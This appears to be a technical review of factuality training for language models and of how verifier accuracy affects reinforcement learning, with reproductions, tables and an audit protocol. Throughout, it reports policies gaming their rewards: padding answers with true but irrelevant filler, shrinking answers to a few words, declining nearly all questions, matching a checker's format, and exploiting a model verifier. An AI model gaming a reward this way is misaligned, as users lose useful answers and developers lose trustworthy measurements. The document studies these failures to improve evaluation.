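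### Rewarding what a model already knows

Li and colleagues at Baidu did the fact-checking before training. They drew eight answers to each question from the base model, split them into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims became a checklist for that question. They also used supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true. During reinforcement learning, the reward depended on how much of the checklist an answer covered, how often it contradicted the checklist, and the small model's estimates of whether its claims were true. Scoring an answer required no searching and took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for FActScore or VeriScore.

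The results depended heavily on the balance between these parts. When the small model's estimate was the only factual reward, FActScore rose to 69.6%, but the answers covered much less. Recall on a set of Wikipedia-based questions fell from 0.66 to 0.37, and on a set of hard prompts an automatic judge preferred only 15% of the answers to the base model's. With half the weight on the checklist, FActScore reached 61.2%, recall rose slightly from 0.66 to 0.68, and the judge preferred 66% of the answers.

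The size of the gain depends on the starting point. The 46.8% in the first table is the score of a model with no instruction training and ten examples in its prompt. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 61.1%, almost exactly what the new method achieved. When Li and colleagues applied their method to that version, FActScore rose by only 3.9 points, to 65.0%. Coverage improved more, with recall on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, rising from 0.41 to 0.69.

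A model can't learn new facts from a checklist made from its own answers. Li and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately, but warn that relying on a model's existing knowledge could reinforce its mistakes. Checking against Wikipedia reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Luo and colleagues used a verifier's labels as training data rather than as a reward. They used VeriScore to mark each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to drop or soften anything that depended on an unreliable step. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. The researchers trained models to reproduce both the labels and the rewritten answers, then trained smaller models further, using a larger trained model as the teacher.

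Average VeriScore F1, which combines precision with a capped count of supported claims, rose by 10.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 5.0 to 5.6 points for three Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter. Since supported claims above the cap don't count, an answer can lose many true statements without scoring lower.

Luo and colleagues also retrained the two reinforcement learning methods for comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, both the VeriScore reward and the binary reward raised F1 by about 6.5 points. On Qwen3 8B, the VeriScore reward lowered F1 by 0.5 points and the binary reward raised it by 0.1. The binary reward's result on Qwen3 8B is hard to reconcile with the original study, which used the same model. If the model had kept its correct biographical claims and dropped most of the incorrect ones, F1 should have risen clearly. Part of the difference may arise because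 researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own.

### Five methods retrained

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic attempt in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They retrained five methods, including the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. FLAME uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on answers ranked by factual precision. FactAlign learns from answers and sentences that an automatic checker marked as good or bad. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning on short questions, and FAITH also adds an estimate of whether the model knows the answer to the prompt. They did not include the binary reward or the methods of Li and Luo.

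Amatya and colleagues first tried to follow each original set-up, and none of the five reproduced completely:

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography score compared with ordinary training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME: answers preferred to those from ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: factual F1 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
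| KnowRL: accuracy of the released model on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
| FAITH without its retrieval stage: precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

Some of these rows look better or worse than they should. FLAME beat ordinary DPO because DPO made the model less factual. In the reproduction, FLAME gained only 0.3 points over plain supervised fine-tuning. FactAlign's retraining failed without the mixture of general data used in the original training, but the originally released model did hold up. On the same 190 prompts, it made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model, and its F1 was 2.7 points higher. The gain was similar, at 3.1 points, with Wikipedia in place of web search. This is the clearest independent support for any of the five, although the grader was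 the same kind of automatic checker that had supplied the training labels.

For a fair comparison, Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with all five methods and graded the results in the same way. All figures except the number of claims are percentages:

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, general requests | TruthfulQA: right | SimpleQA: declined |
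|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 41.6 | 81.2 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 62.1 | 42.4 | 85.1 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 59.8 | 43.5 | 81.3 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 58.2 | 40.3 | 82.2 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 | 23.1 | 41.4 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 10.1 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

No method substantially improved on the untrained model. Only FactGRPO made a statistically significant gain that was not a product of one-word answers. After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, its F1 on biographies was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. This gain was significant when the formula required 20 supported claims for full recall, but not when it required 23.

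FactGRPO also became worse at short questions. On SimpleQA, a set of hard trivia questions, the untrained model declined to answer 81% and got 15% wrong. FactGRPO declined 41% and got 53% wrong, while its correct answers rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%. Nearly all of this change was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Most other results also changed little after that stage, with later training (DPO, reinforcement learning or similar) moving long-answer scores by less than three points.

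### Filler, one-word answers and refusals

Amatya and colleagues identified three ways a model can score well without being more useful or better informed. The most relevant to FactGRPO is *filler*, their term for claims that are supported but don't address the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This response scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. It would have scored 0 if it had stopped after saying it had no information, because it would have made no claims. In another case, the model wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead of a little-known person called Te Kanawa.

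These examples come from a first run in which the researchers left out the relevance term. When they trained the model again with the full reward, answers with more filler still received higher rewards.

It is less clear that training taught the model to write filler. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, but that was the lowest share among the trained models that wrote long answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 points for FactGRPO and 7 for the untrained model. On general requests, it lowered precision by 15 points for FactGRPO and 13 for the untrained model. Filler certainly raises the reward, and the results of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suggest that a policy can learn to write it, but this shorter run doesn't show that happening.

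FAITH's one-word answers are a more obvious case. Its supervised fine-tuning used short answers to trivia questions, and the average biography then shrank from 274 words to 3. These biographies had the highest precision in the table, because a model that says almost nothing can make few mistakes. On general requests, most of the model's answers contained no checkable claim and were scored as zero. Excluding them would raise its precision from 10.1% to 78.1%.

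KnowRL benefited from refusals. Its reward gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so declining earns more reward whenever p is below 2/3, which is nearly always the case on hard trivia. In four of the researchers' runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. This did not happen in a run that used the published learning rate and a preliminary supervised stage.

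The released KnowRL model also refuses most questions. In a test of 500 SimpleQA questions, refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% after training. Accuracy among the attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as the table of reproductions shows. The published improvement is therefore real as the paper defines it, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### People check 300 claims

To check VeriScore's verdicts, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. They saw the search results but not VeriScore's verdicts, and could not use their own knowledge. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Where the two researchers gave the same label, VeriScore agreed with them 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The researchers agreed with each other only 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. VeriScore seems to do better than the researchers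 partly because the 84% leaves out the claims they disagreed about. It agreed with one researcher 80% of the time and with the other 75%.

The annotators' shared label matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore was therefore too strict here, whereas its own validation had found it too lenient. The researchers sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so agreement on ordinary output would differ. In biographies, VeriScore accepted about 35% of the untrained model's claims. At that rate, agreement would be 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.65, or about 76%.

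Based on the same figures, the precision scores appear much too low. If 35% of rejected claims were in fact supported, the untrained model's true precision on biographies was about 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or 57%, rather than the measured 35%. VeriScore would then be accepting about 60% of supported claims and 2% of unsupported ones, which gives a Youden's J of roughly 0.57. A real improvement of 10 points would appear as fewer than 6, and a small one could easily be indistinguishable from noise. These estimates are rough because the error rates combine all six models and two kinds of prompt. Fifty claims per model are too few to show whether VeriScore was stricter with some models than others.

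The annotators also checked the language model used to filter out irrelevant claims. They agreed that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but that only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, so the filter overcounts irrelevant claims.

Changing the evidence used to check claims had a larger effect than any of the training methods. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FactGRPO and FLAME, which had scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence, now scored above it. FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant, so anyone using only Wikipedia would have concluded that the method worked.

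### What the original authors could answer

Amatya and colleagues contacted the teams behind all five methods, but only FAITH's had replied by the time they published. The other teams could reasonably object to how their methods were reproduced. For example, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues updated all of the model's weights over about 3,700 steps, using 40 powerful graphics processors for the reinforcement learning itself. The reproduction ran for 400 steps and trained only a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed, and the reward hardly rose. Amatya and colleagues say that this run tests only a tenth of the training budget, not the method.

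One discrepancy that Amatya and colleagues list is that the released code sets the weight on detail to zero. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues could also object to this one, because their paper states the same setting for the main model.

The short reinforcement learning run doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because their results already differed after supervised fine-tuning, which comes first. In the original study, fine-tuning raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 examples, but precision only rose from 35.1% to 35.3%. The adapter might be responsible. The two groups also used different sets of biographies and ran their searches at different times, and the untrained model scored nine points higher in the reproduction, which may have left less room for improvement.

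Other authors could object that the shared comparison left out parts of their methods. The complete FAITH system, which had a published gain of about ten points, includes a retrieval stage that Amatya and colleagues omitted because its data arrived too late. FLAME's central idea is to train a model on its own answers so that it doesn't imitate facts it doesn't know. In the comparison, Llama 3.1 8B learned from answers written by a much larger Llama 2 model, and so lost that benefit.

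The comparison covers one 8-billion-parameter model and four English datasets, and each method was trained only once, so a second run could have changed the ranking. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that these methods cannot work, especially given the 6.5-point gains that Luo and colleagues found when they trained a Llama model of the same size with the VeriScore and binary rewards. It is better evidence that the methods are fragile, because a reasonable attempt to reproduce a published 20-point gain should show some improvement. The findings about refusals and one-word answers don't depend on the training budget, and KnowRL's refusals appear in the released model.

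### Mistakes that people don't notice

Even a real fall in errors may not help users much if the remaining errors are harder to spot. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, using models that answer questions about images. Users can check such answers against the image, but they still miss some mistakes. For example, it is easy to see that a cloudy sky isn't clear, but hard to tell from a photograph whether a boat is made of wood.

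Sixty-five volunteers judged statements about images, with five people per statement and 20 seconds for each. An error counted as *obvious* if at least four of the five people judged it correctly, and as *elusive* if at most two did, or if three did but typically needed more than 12 seconds. The finished dataset has 1,114 obvious errors, 715 elusive ones and 899 examples without an error.

They then trained three models with two versions of DAPO, a relative of GRPO. The ordinary version gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other, DAPO-V, also subtracted a penalty from wrong answers in proportion to the share of volunteers who had misjudged the question. If the penalty's weight is 1, a wrong answer earns −0.8 when four out of five volunteers misjudged the question and 0 when none did. The weight rises automatically when the model makes too many mistakes that most volunteers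 would miss. The researchers also omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have cancelled the difference between questions.

| Model | Elusive errors avoided: before / DAPO / DAPO-V | Obvious errors avoided: before / DAPO / DAPO-V |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 28% / 44% / 54% | 50% / 77% / 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38% / 59% / 65% | 66% / 83% / 83% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 33% / 57% / 65% | 53% / 81% / 82% |

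Ordinary training reduced both kinds of error but left many more elusive errors than obvious ones. The adjustable penalty reduced elusive errors by a further 6 to 10 points without increasing obvious ones. On the two Qwen models, its extra emphasis on elusive errors made overall accuracy slightly lower than with a fixed penalty.

Unlike the studies of text, this one showed people the trained models' own mistakes. Ten participants looked at 100 incorrect sentences from each version of the LLaVA model without knowing which version had produced them. They caught 70% of the original model's errors. Pang and colleagues report that ordinary training made the remaining errors harder to detect, and that participants caught the DAPO-V model's errors most often and most quickly.

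The method would be difficult to apply to long factual answers. It requires an answer key for every training question and several people's judgements on at least some of them. The volunteers could check each statement against a single picture, but most people would have nothing to check a claim about an obscure botanist against, so nearly every error would be elusive.

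## Does a more accurate verifier produce a larger gain?

Replacing a very bad judge with a good one usually improves the policy. A difference of a few points in accuracy predicts improvement much less reliably, and in some experiments the less accurate judge produced the better policy. RewardBench 2 scores, for example, stopped predicting PPO results once they passed about 50%.

There are two possible explanations. Accuracy may matter, but benchmarks may measure it on outputs unlike those the judge scores in training. Or accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure, because it leaves out things that affect learning, such as which kind of mistake the judge makes. Better test sets would help only with the first problem.

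### The "accuracy paradox"

In an early experiment on factuality, too much reward-model accuracy seemed to do harm. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used PPO to train T5, a family of language models from 2020, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They trained their factuality reward models for 2 to 1,256 steps, which gave accuracies from 64% to 77%. The best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. The same was true for relevance and completeness reward models, and for all three sizes of T5 they tried. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a very accurate reward model makes the policy overfit.

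The evidence for this is weak. Another reward model, not a person, graded the policies' answers, and its accuracy was 77.8%, hardly better than that of the best reward model used in training. A grader that is wrong more than one time in five could easily rank two similar policies in the wrong order.

The researchers' method of finding the best policy also favours reward models in the middle of the accuracy range. They measured the policies at regular intervals and picked out the top results. Because only one reward model can be the most accurate and many lie in between, the highest score would usually fall in the middle by chance alone.

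The grader and the most accurate reward model did the same task about equally well, so they probably shared some mistakes. This should have inflated the grader's scores for the policy trained on that reward model. The policy still did not come first, which counts in the experiment's favour.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result. They attribute the factuality reward model's success to more varied rewards, but their own measurements show that its rewards were higher and less variable. The policy trained on it had also moved further from its starting point on average, so the comparison may partly reflect how much each policy changed.

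The experiment suggests that a difference of a few points in accuracy isn't enough to tell which of several similar reward models will work best. It doesn't show that making a reward model less accurate would help. All the reward models had the same architecture, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for current policies.

### A policy that stopped answering

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1, and declining to answer 0. They compared two verifiers, using a rule-based program to check the policy's answers against the reference answers in one run and a language model in another.

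The table shows what happened to the questions, in per cent. The shares for the rule-based run follow from its published error rate and its "truthfulness" score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones:

| Verifier and reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Rule-based verifier | 0 | 3.6 | 96.4 |
| Language model | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
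| Language model, with −1 for declining as well | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |

The model trained with the rule-based verifier had the lowest error rate but was useless. Wei and colleagues say that the language-model verifier captured partial correctness and subtle errors better. False negatives, where the verifier rejects correct answers, would explain the collapse more directly. If the verifier accepts an attempt with probability a, the average reward for attempting is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, which is less than the reward of 0 for declining whenever a is below one half. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 80% of the time. With a perfect verifier, the average reward for attempting it is 0.6. If the verifier accepts only 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones, a is 0.48 and the average reward is −0.04, so the policy does better by declining a question it can usually answer.

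Rule-based verifiers can be much worse than that on text answers. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 answers, half of them correct, and at least two people compared each one with a reference answer. Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker for mathematics, correctly judged 85.6% of numerical answers but only 51.6% of short text answers, where guessing would score 50%. The rules in *TruthRL* may have suited text better, so this only suggests what went wrong.

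In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, false negatives mostly slowed learning. The policy had to answer, so it could avoid penalties only by producing answers that the verifier accepted. A policy that can decline to answer can avoid penalties more easily by declining.

The last row of the table shows how much the reward matters with the same verifier. When declining to answer received the same reward as a wrong answer, the policy answered almost everything. Its wrong answers doubled, while its correct answers rose by less than four points.

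Only language models graded these policies, but three different ones gave similar truthfulness scores, from 35.6 to 39.7, to the policy trained with the language-model verifier. The collapse is not in doubt, because refusals are easy to recognise. Still, the comparison covers only two verifiers and doesn't measure how often either agrees with people. It shows that a bad enough verifier can ruin a policy, but not how much an extra point of verifier accuracy would improve one.

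### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

To study this question, researchers need many judges whose accuracy they can control. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true judge and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave them 90 pairings without needing human labels.

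For each pairing, they improved the same starting policy with the substitute and with the true judge, and calculated

share of the gain kept = (true score after using the substitute − starting score) / (true score after using the true judge − starting score)

If the true judge raises the true score by 2 points and the substitute raises it by 1.2, the substitute keeps 60% of the gain.

Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, had a rank correlation with this measure of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's tau for PPO was 0.47, so if we ignore ties, the more accurate of two substitutes produced the better policy about 73% of the time. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for correlations of this size, but they also found that substitutes with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

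Two judges with the same accuracy can produce different gains. For example, four answers to a question might be worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Judge A orders them correctly except that it swaps the best two, and Judge B swaps only the worst two. Each gets five of the six pairs right, an accuracy of 83%. In best-of-four sampling, Judge A picks the answer worth 3 points and Judge B picks the one worth 4.

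Consistent with this, accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test pairs compared a high-ranking answer with a middling one. The researchers suggest that PPO pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, so mistakes in ranking good answers matter more. For best-of-N, accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers was a better predictor. This is harder to explain, since best-of-N keeps only the top answer, although the researchers point out that it changes the policy's output less than PPO does.

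They also tested whether accuracy predicts better when the test answers come from the policy itself. These are the rank correlations:

| Source of the test answers | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (various models) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| The policy, Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Accuracy on the policy's own answers gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-N, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. This is evidence against the simplest form of the idea that benchmarks test judges on the wrong outputs. However, the policy wrote these answers before training. Accuracy on the answers it writes later, which the judge also has to score, might be a better predictor.

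How well accuracy predicted the result also depended on the choice of questions. With best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the result on mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on chat pairs. With PPO, the correlation was only 0.15 even for mathematics pairs, perhaps because training on one kind of question affects the policy's answers to others. Accuracy was a better predictor when the test used more answers per question, even when the total cost of labelling stayed the same.

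These results all measure agreement with another reward model, and the ten judges differ only in how many of their training labels were wrong. Judges with different designs may vary more at the same accuracy.

### Verifiers with an answer key

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, set out to replace rule-based checkers. Rules typically extract the final answer by its format and can fail to notice that "one hundred" and "100" are the same. The researchers trained language models of several sizes on about 43,000 labelled responses to decide whether an answer matches the reference. They reported accuracy above 95% on responses that people had labelled. Yan and colleagues tested one of these models independently:

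| Type of answer in VerifyBench | Math-Verify | xVerify 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 85.6% | 93.8% |
| Mathematical expressions | 75.6% | 89.6% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 95.2% |
| Short text | 51.6% | 89.2% |
| All | 67.0% | 92.0% |

However, Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify beat Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a reward. They also mention that policies learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. This probably explains much of the discrepancy, because a policy can reduce Math-Verify's false negatives by learning the format it accepts, whereas the answers in a benchmark are fixed. If the training questions were mathematical, the verifiers were also already closer in accuracy. A policy that answers in words might gain more from the better verifier, since the accuracy gap on such answers is almost 38 points.

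Other improvements helped somewhat more. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which uses a small language model to re-examine only the answers that the rules reject. Those verdicts are the most likely to be wrong, because rule-based checkers in mathematics are nearly always right when they accept an answer but miss 7% to 14% of the correct ones. TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points, and a different combination of rules and a model added 2.3. Results from separate experiments aren't strictly comparable, but all these gains are small compared with the differences in the verifiers' measured accuracy.

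A larger verifier produced a larger gain in the programming experiments of Plesner and colleagues. The survey reports a best reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. In another experiment, the policy learned to exploit a language model verifier even though researchers had fine-tuned it to verify answers. From about step 450, the training reward kept rising while the true reward fell.

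The clearest sign that accuracy matters comes from a training experiment in *VerifyBench*, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, and judges with 92% or more improved it. The gap between the two groups is too wide to show how accurate a judge must be before training helps, and that threshold would probably differ for other tasks.

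The harm done by a judge with 81% accuracy is surprising. VerifyBench contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so 81% accuracy corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.62. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to a verifier, their policy still improved with a J of 0.3. Random errors at the benchmark's rate are therefore unlikely to have caused the harm. Either the policy learned to exploit the weaker judges' errors, or those judges were less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark.

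A judge's accuracy can change that much between sets of answers. Yan and colleagues built a harder set from answers on which five strong language models had split three to two. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% on the standard set to 72.6% on the hard one, while Math-Verify's rose from 67.0% to 76.0%. This selection put language models in particular at a disadvantage, and 71% of the hard answers are wrong, which favours a checker that rejects too many answers. Even so, a developer who looked at only one of the sets would not have known that the order could reverse.

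### Checklists and rubrics

When a request has no answer key, a judge can work from a list of criteria. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write a separate checklist for each instruction. Each item had to cover a single aspect of quality and be objective enough to check automatically. They chose this design partly because earlier work had found false positives more damaging in training than false negatives.

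Gupta and Joshi report that the checklist judge was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies. Among these studies, this is the most direct example of a less accurate judge producing a larger gain, although it concerns instruction following, not factuality. RewardBench mixes chat, safety, programming and mathematics, and asks which of two whole responses is better. A judge that checks whether a response meets specific requirements could do poorly on that test and still do its job in training well. The result therefore shows that one general benchmark can't rank different types of judge, but accuracy on the requirements themselves may still matter.

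Checklists are also vulnerable to reward hacking. In early experiments, some policies wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response the user had asked for.

A better judge can't make up for bad criteria either. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained policies on rubrics, lists of criteria with credit for each one met. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not met grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend. But when other judges compared the answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Similarly, a factuality verifier that judged every claim correctly would still have rewarded the true but irrelevant statements that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they trained for precision alone.

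### Testing on the mistakes a model makes

Unlike these experiments, *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) isolates the effect of the test set, using verifiers that check statements about videos. It uses selection instead of training, which makes the result easier to interpret but leaves open how a policy would adapt.

For each of 400 videos, the researchers prepared a true statement and two false ones. For one video, the true statement was that some jars were partly hidden when a mobile phone first appeared. One false statement was that the phone never appeared, and the other was that the jars were fully visible when it first appeared. Two annotators checked every statement and agreed on 98.2% of the verdicts.

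Four verifiers then had to pick the true statement over each kind of false one. Separately, another model wrote five answers to a question about each video, and each verifier picked one. The model's first answer was correct for 44.0% of the videos. The last column gives the accuracy of the verifiers' picks, with ranges where the correctness of a few answers is unknown:

| Verifier | Against denials | Against wrong details | Accuracy of its picks |
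|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 86.5% | 54.5% | 47.8–48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 66.6% | 65.5% | 53.3–53.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 63.3% | 59.0% | 50.5–50.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 37.5% | 59.4% | 46.5% |

A developer who chose a verifier by its score on denials would pick InternVL, which had by far the highest score, and get about half the improvement that Qwen offers. InternVL's score had little to do with the videos. It still rejected 74.6% of the denials when it was given no video, presumably because a statement that something never happens seems unlikely to be true when the question is about that thing.

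The test on wrong details identified the best verifier because it resembled the mistakes in the answers. Of 100 wrong answers that people classified, 73 got a detail wrong and only 3 denied the event. But the test didn't predict the whole ranking, since Molmo came second on wrong details and last at picking answers. This may be partly because the verifiers compared two statements in the test but scored answers one at a time when picking.

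Weng and Huang could not repeat the selection experiment on a second set of videos, because only 9% of the groups of answers contained both a right and a wrong one. In the other groups, every choice gives the same result, so even a perfect verifier would beat random selection by less than 9 points overall, compared with about 29 points on the first set. The same limit applies in GRPO, so a small gain from a better verifier can mean that the policy's answers were too alike.

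### Wrong outputs or wrong quantity?

The video experiment is the best evidence that benchmarks measure accuracy on the wrong outputs. Changing only the false statements in the test, with the same verifiers and answers, changed which verifier scored best. The reversal between the two parts of *VerifyBench* also supports this conclusion.

Choosing the right outputs would not make accuracy sufficient, however. With the reward from *TruthRL*, two verifiers can be equally accurate on the policy's own answers and still push it in opposite directions. Suppose that half of its attempted answers are correct. A strict verifier accepts half of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, while a lenient verifier accepts all of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. If the policy has a probability p of getting a particular question right, the average rewards are:

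| Verifier | Accuracy | Youden's J | Reward for attempting | Reward for declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75% | 0.5 | p − 1 | 0 |
| Lenient | 75% | 0.5 | p | 0 |
| Perfect | 100% | 1 | 2p − 1 | 0 |

Under the strict verifier, an attempt never gets more reward than declining, even if the policy is certain to be right, so the policy should learn to decline everything. Under the lenient verifier, an attempt never gets less reward than declining, even if the policy is certain to be wrong, so the policy should learn to guess. The two verifiers have the same accuracy and J, so telling them apart requires their separate false-positive and false-negative rates.

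Accuracy also doesn't measure how spread out a judge's scores are, so choosing better test answers would not have shown why training with Razin and colleagues' compressed reward was slow.

The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments on factuality can't show which matters more. To find out, researchers would need to measure several factuality verifiers on the policy's answers throughout training and then have people grade the finished policies, and none of these studies did both.

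## How should a verifier be tested before and during training?

A benchmark score can rule out a very bad verifier, but a developer also needs to know how well the verifier judges outputs from the policy that will train against it. These steps are based mostly on failures described in earlier sections.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Draw claims from the policy's own answers | Error rates differ between models and subjects |
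| 2. Sample accepted and rejected claims separately | A random sample may contain few of the rarer verdict |
| 3. Have at least two people label each claim without seeing the verdict | Seeing a verdict can influence annotators, and one person working alone makes mistakes that count against the verifier |
| 4. Report false-positive and false-negative rates, with intervals | Equally accurate verifiers can push a policy in opposite directions |
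| 5. Probe with irrelevant, repeated and vague claims | These can raise the reward even if every verdict is right |
| 6. Let the verifier choose among N answers and have people grade its choices | This shows what the verifier favours, without a training run |
| 7. Label new claims as training proceeds | Error rates change with the policy |
| 8. Grade the finished model with a different verifier, different evidence and people | A policy that exploits one verifier may also fool a similar one |

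### Labelling the claims

The 300-claim audit by Amatya and colleagues is a good model for the first three steps. They took at most one claim from each answer, which is sensible because a verifier's mistakes tend to cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of rule-based checkers in which failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, eight answers give only as much information as 1.7 independent ones, though part of the correlation may reflect how hard the question was.

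Annotators saw the prompt, the claim, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results. They marked a claim as supported only if the evidence covered every part of it, and as not supported only if the evidence contradicted some part. Otherwise they chose "cannot tell", for example when the evidence was about another person with the same name. Developers should keep this third option even if they later merge it with "not supported", because a policy that states unverifiable truths needs a different fix from one that states falsehoods.

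The two annotators gave the same label to only 203 claims. A third person could have settled the others, which were probably the hardest.

### How many claims to label

To estimate a rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

labelled items. For a false-positive rate near 20% and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246. All 246 must be claims that people label false, so if one claim in five is false, people have to label about 1,230 random claims. The other 984 or so would also give the false-negative rate to within about 2 points.

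Sampling by verdict can reduce this number because the developer can measure the acceptance rate without any human labels. If a is that rate, u the share of accepted claims that are false, and v the share of rejected claims that are false, then

false-positive rate = a·u / (a·u + (1 − a)·v)

This is the reweighting described earlier, written out for one rate. Verifier 1 accepts 72% of claims, and 5.6% of those it accepts and 57.1% of those it rejects are false, so the formula gives 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. The number of labels it needs depends on the split:

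| Sample for Verifier 1 | Labels needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|
| Random, ignoring the acceptance rate | 1,230 |
| Random, using the formula | 1,030 |
| Half accepted, half rejected | 1,400 |
| 810 accepted, 170 rejected | 980 |

The best split needs a fifth fewer labels than a random sample, while an equal split needs more. Only one accepted claim in 18 is false, so estimating that share well takes many accepted claims. A pilot of 100 or 200 claims would show roughly which split to use. Labelling 980 claims would cost about $7,350 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid.

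The saving is much larger if the developer wants to know how often *rejections* are right. That estimate requires about 270 rejected claims, and Verifier 2 rejects only about 10% of claims, so a random sample would need about 2,600 claims to include enough rejections.

The intervals account for sampling error but not labelling mistakes. If annotators mislabelled 10% of claims at random, as in the earlier example, Verifier 1's false-positive rate would appear to be 40%, no matter how many claims they labelled.

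### Probing the reward

A verifier can judge every claim correctly and still reward a bad answer, as several examples from Amatya and colleagues show. VeriScore extracted bare titles from a list of songs by the singer Mindy Smith and counted them as supported claims. It also credited two versions, differing only in "a" and "an", of the statement that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, a policy described the Shaolin Temple instead and scored 0.84 on the factual part of its reward.

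To test for these problems, a developer can take answers that people have already checked and add true sentences on another subject, reworded copies of existing claims, or vague praise. If the reward rises, the developer needs to change the reward or the claim splitter, since better verdicts won't help. The unchanged answers are also worth scoring twice. When Amatya and colleagues did this, VeriScore extracted the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of the answers.

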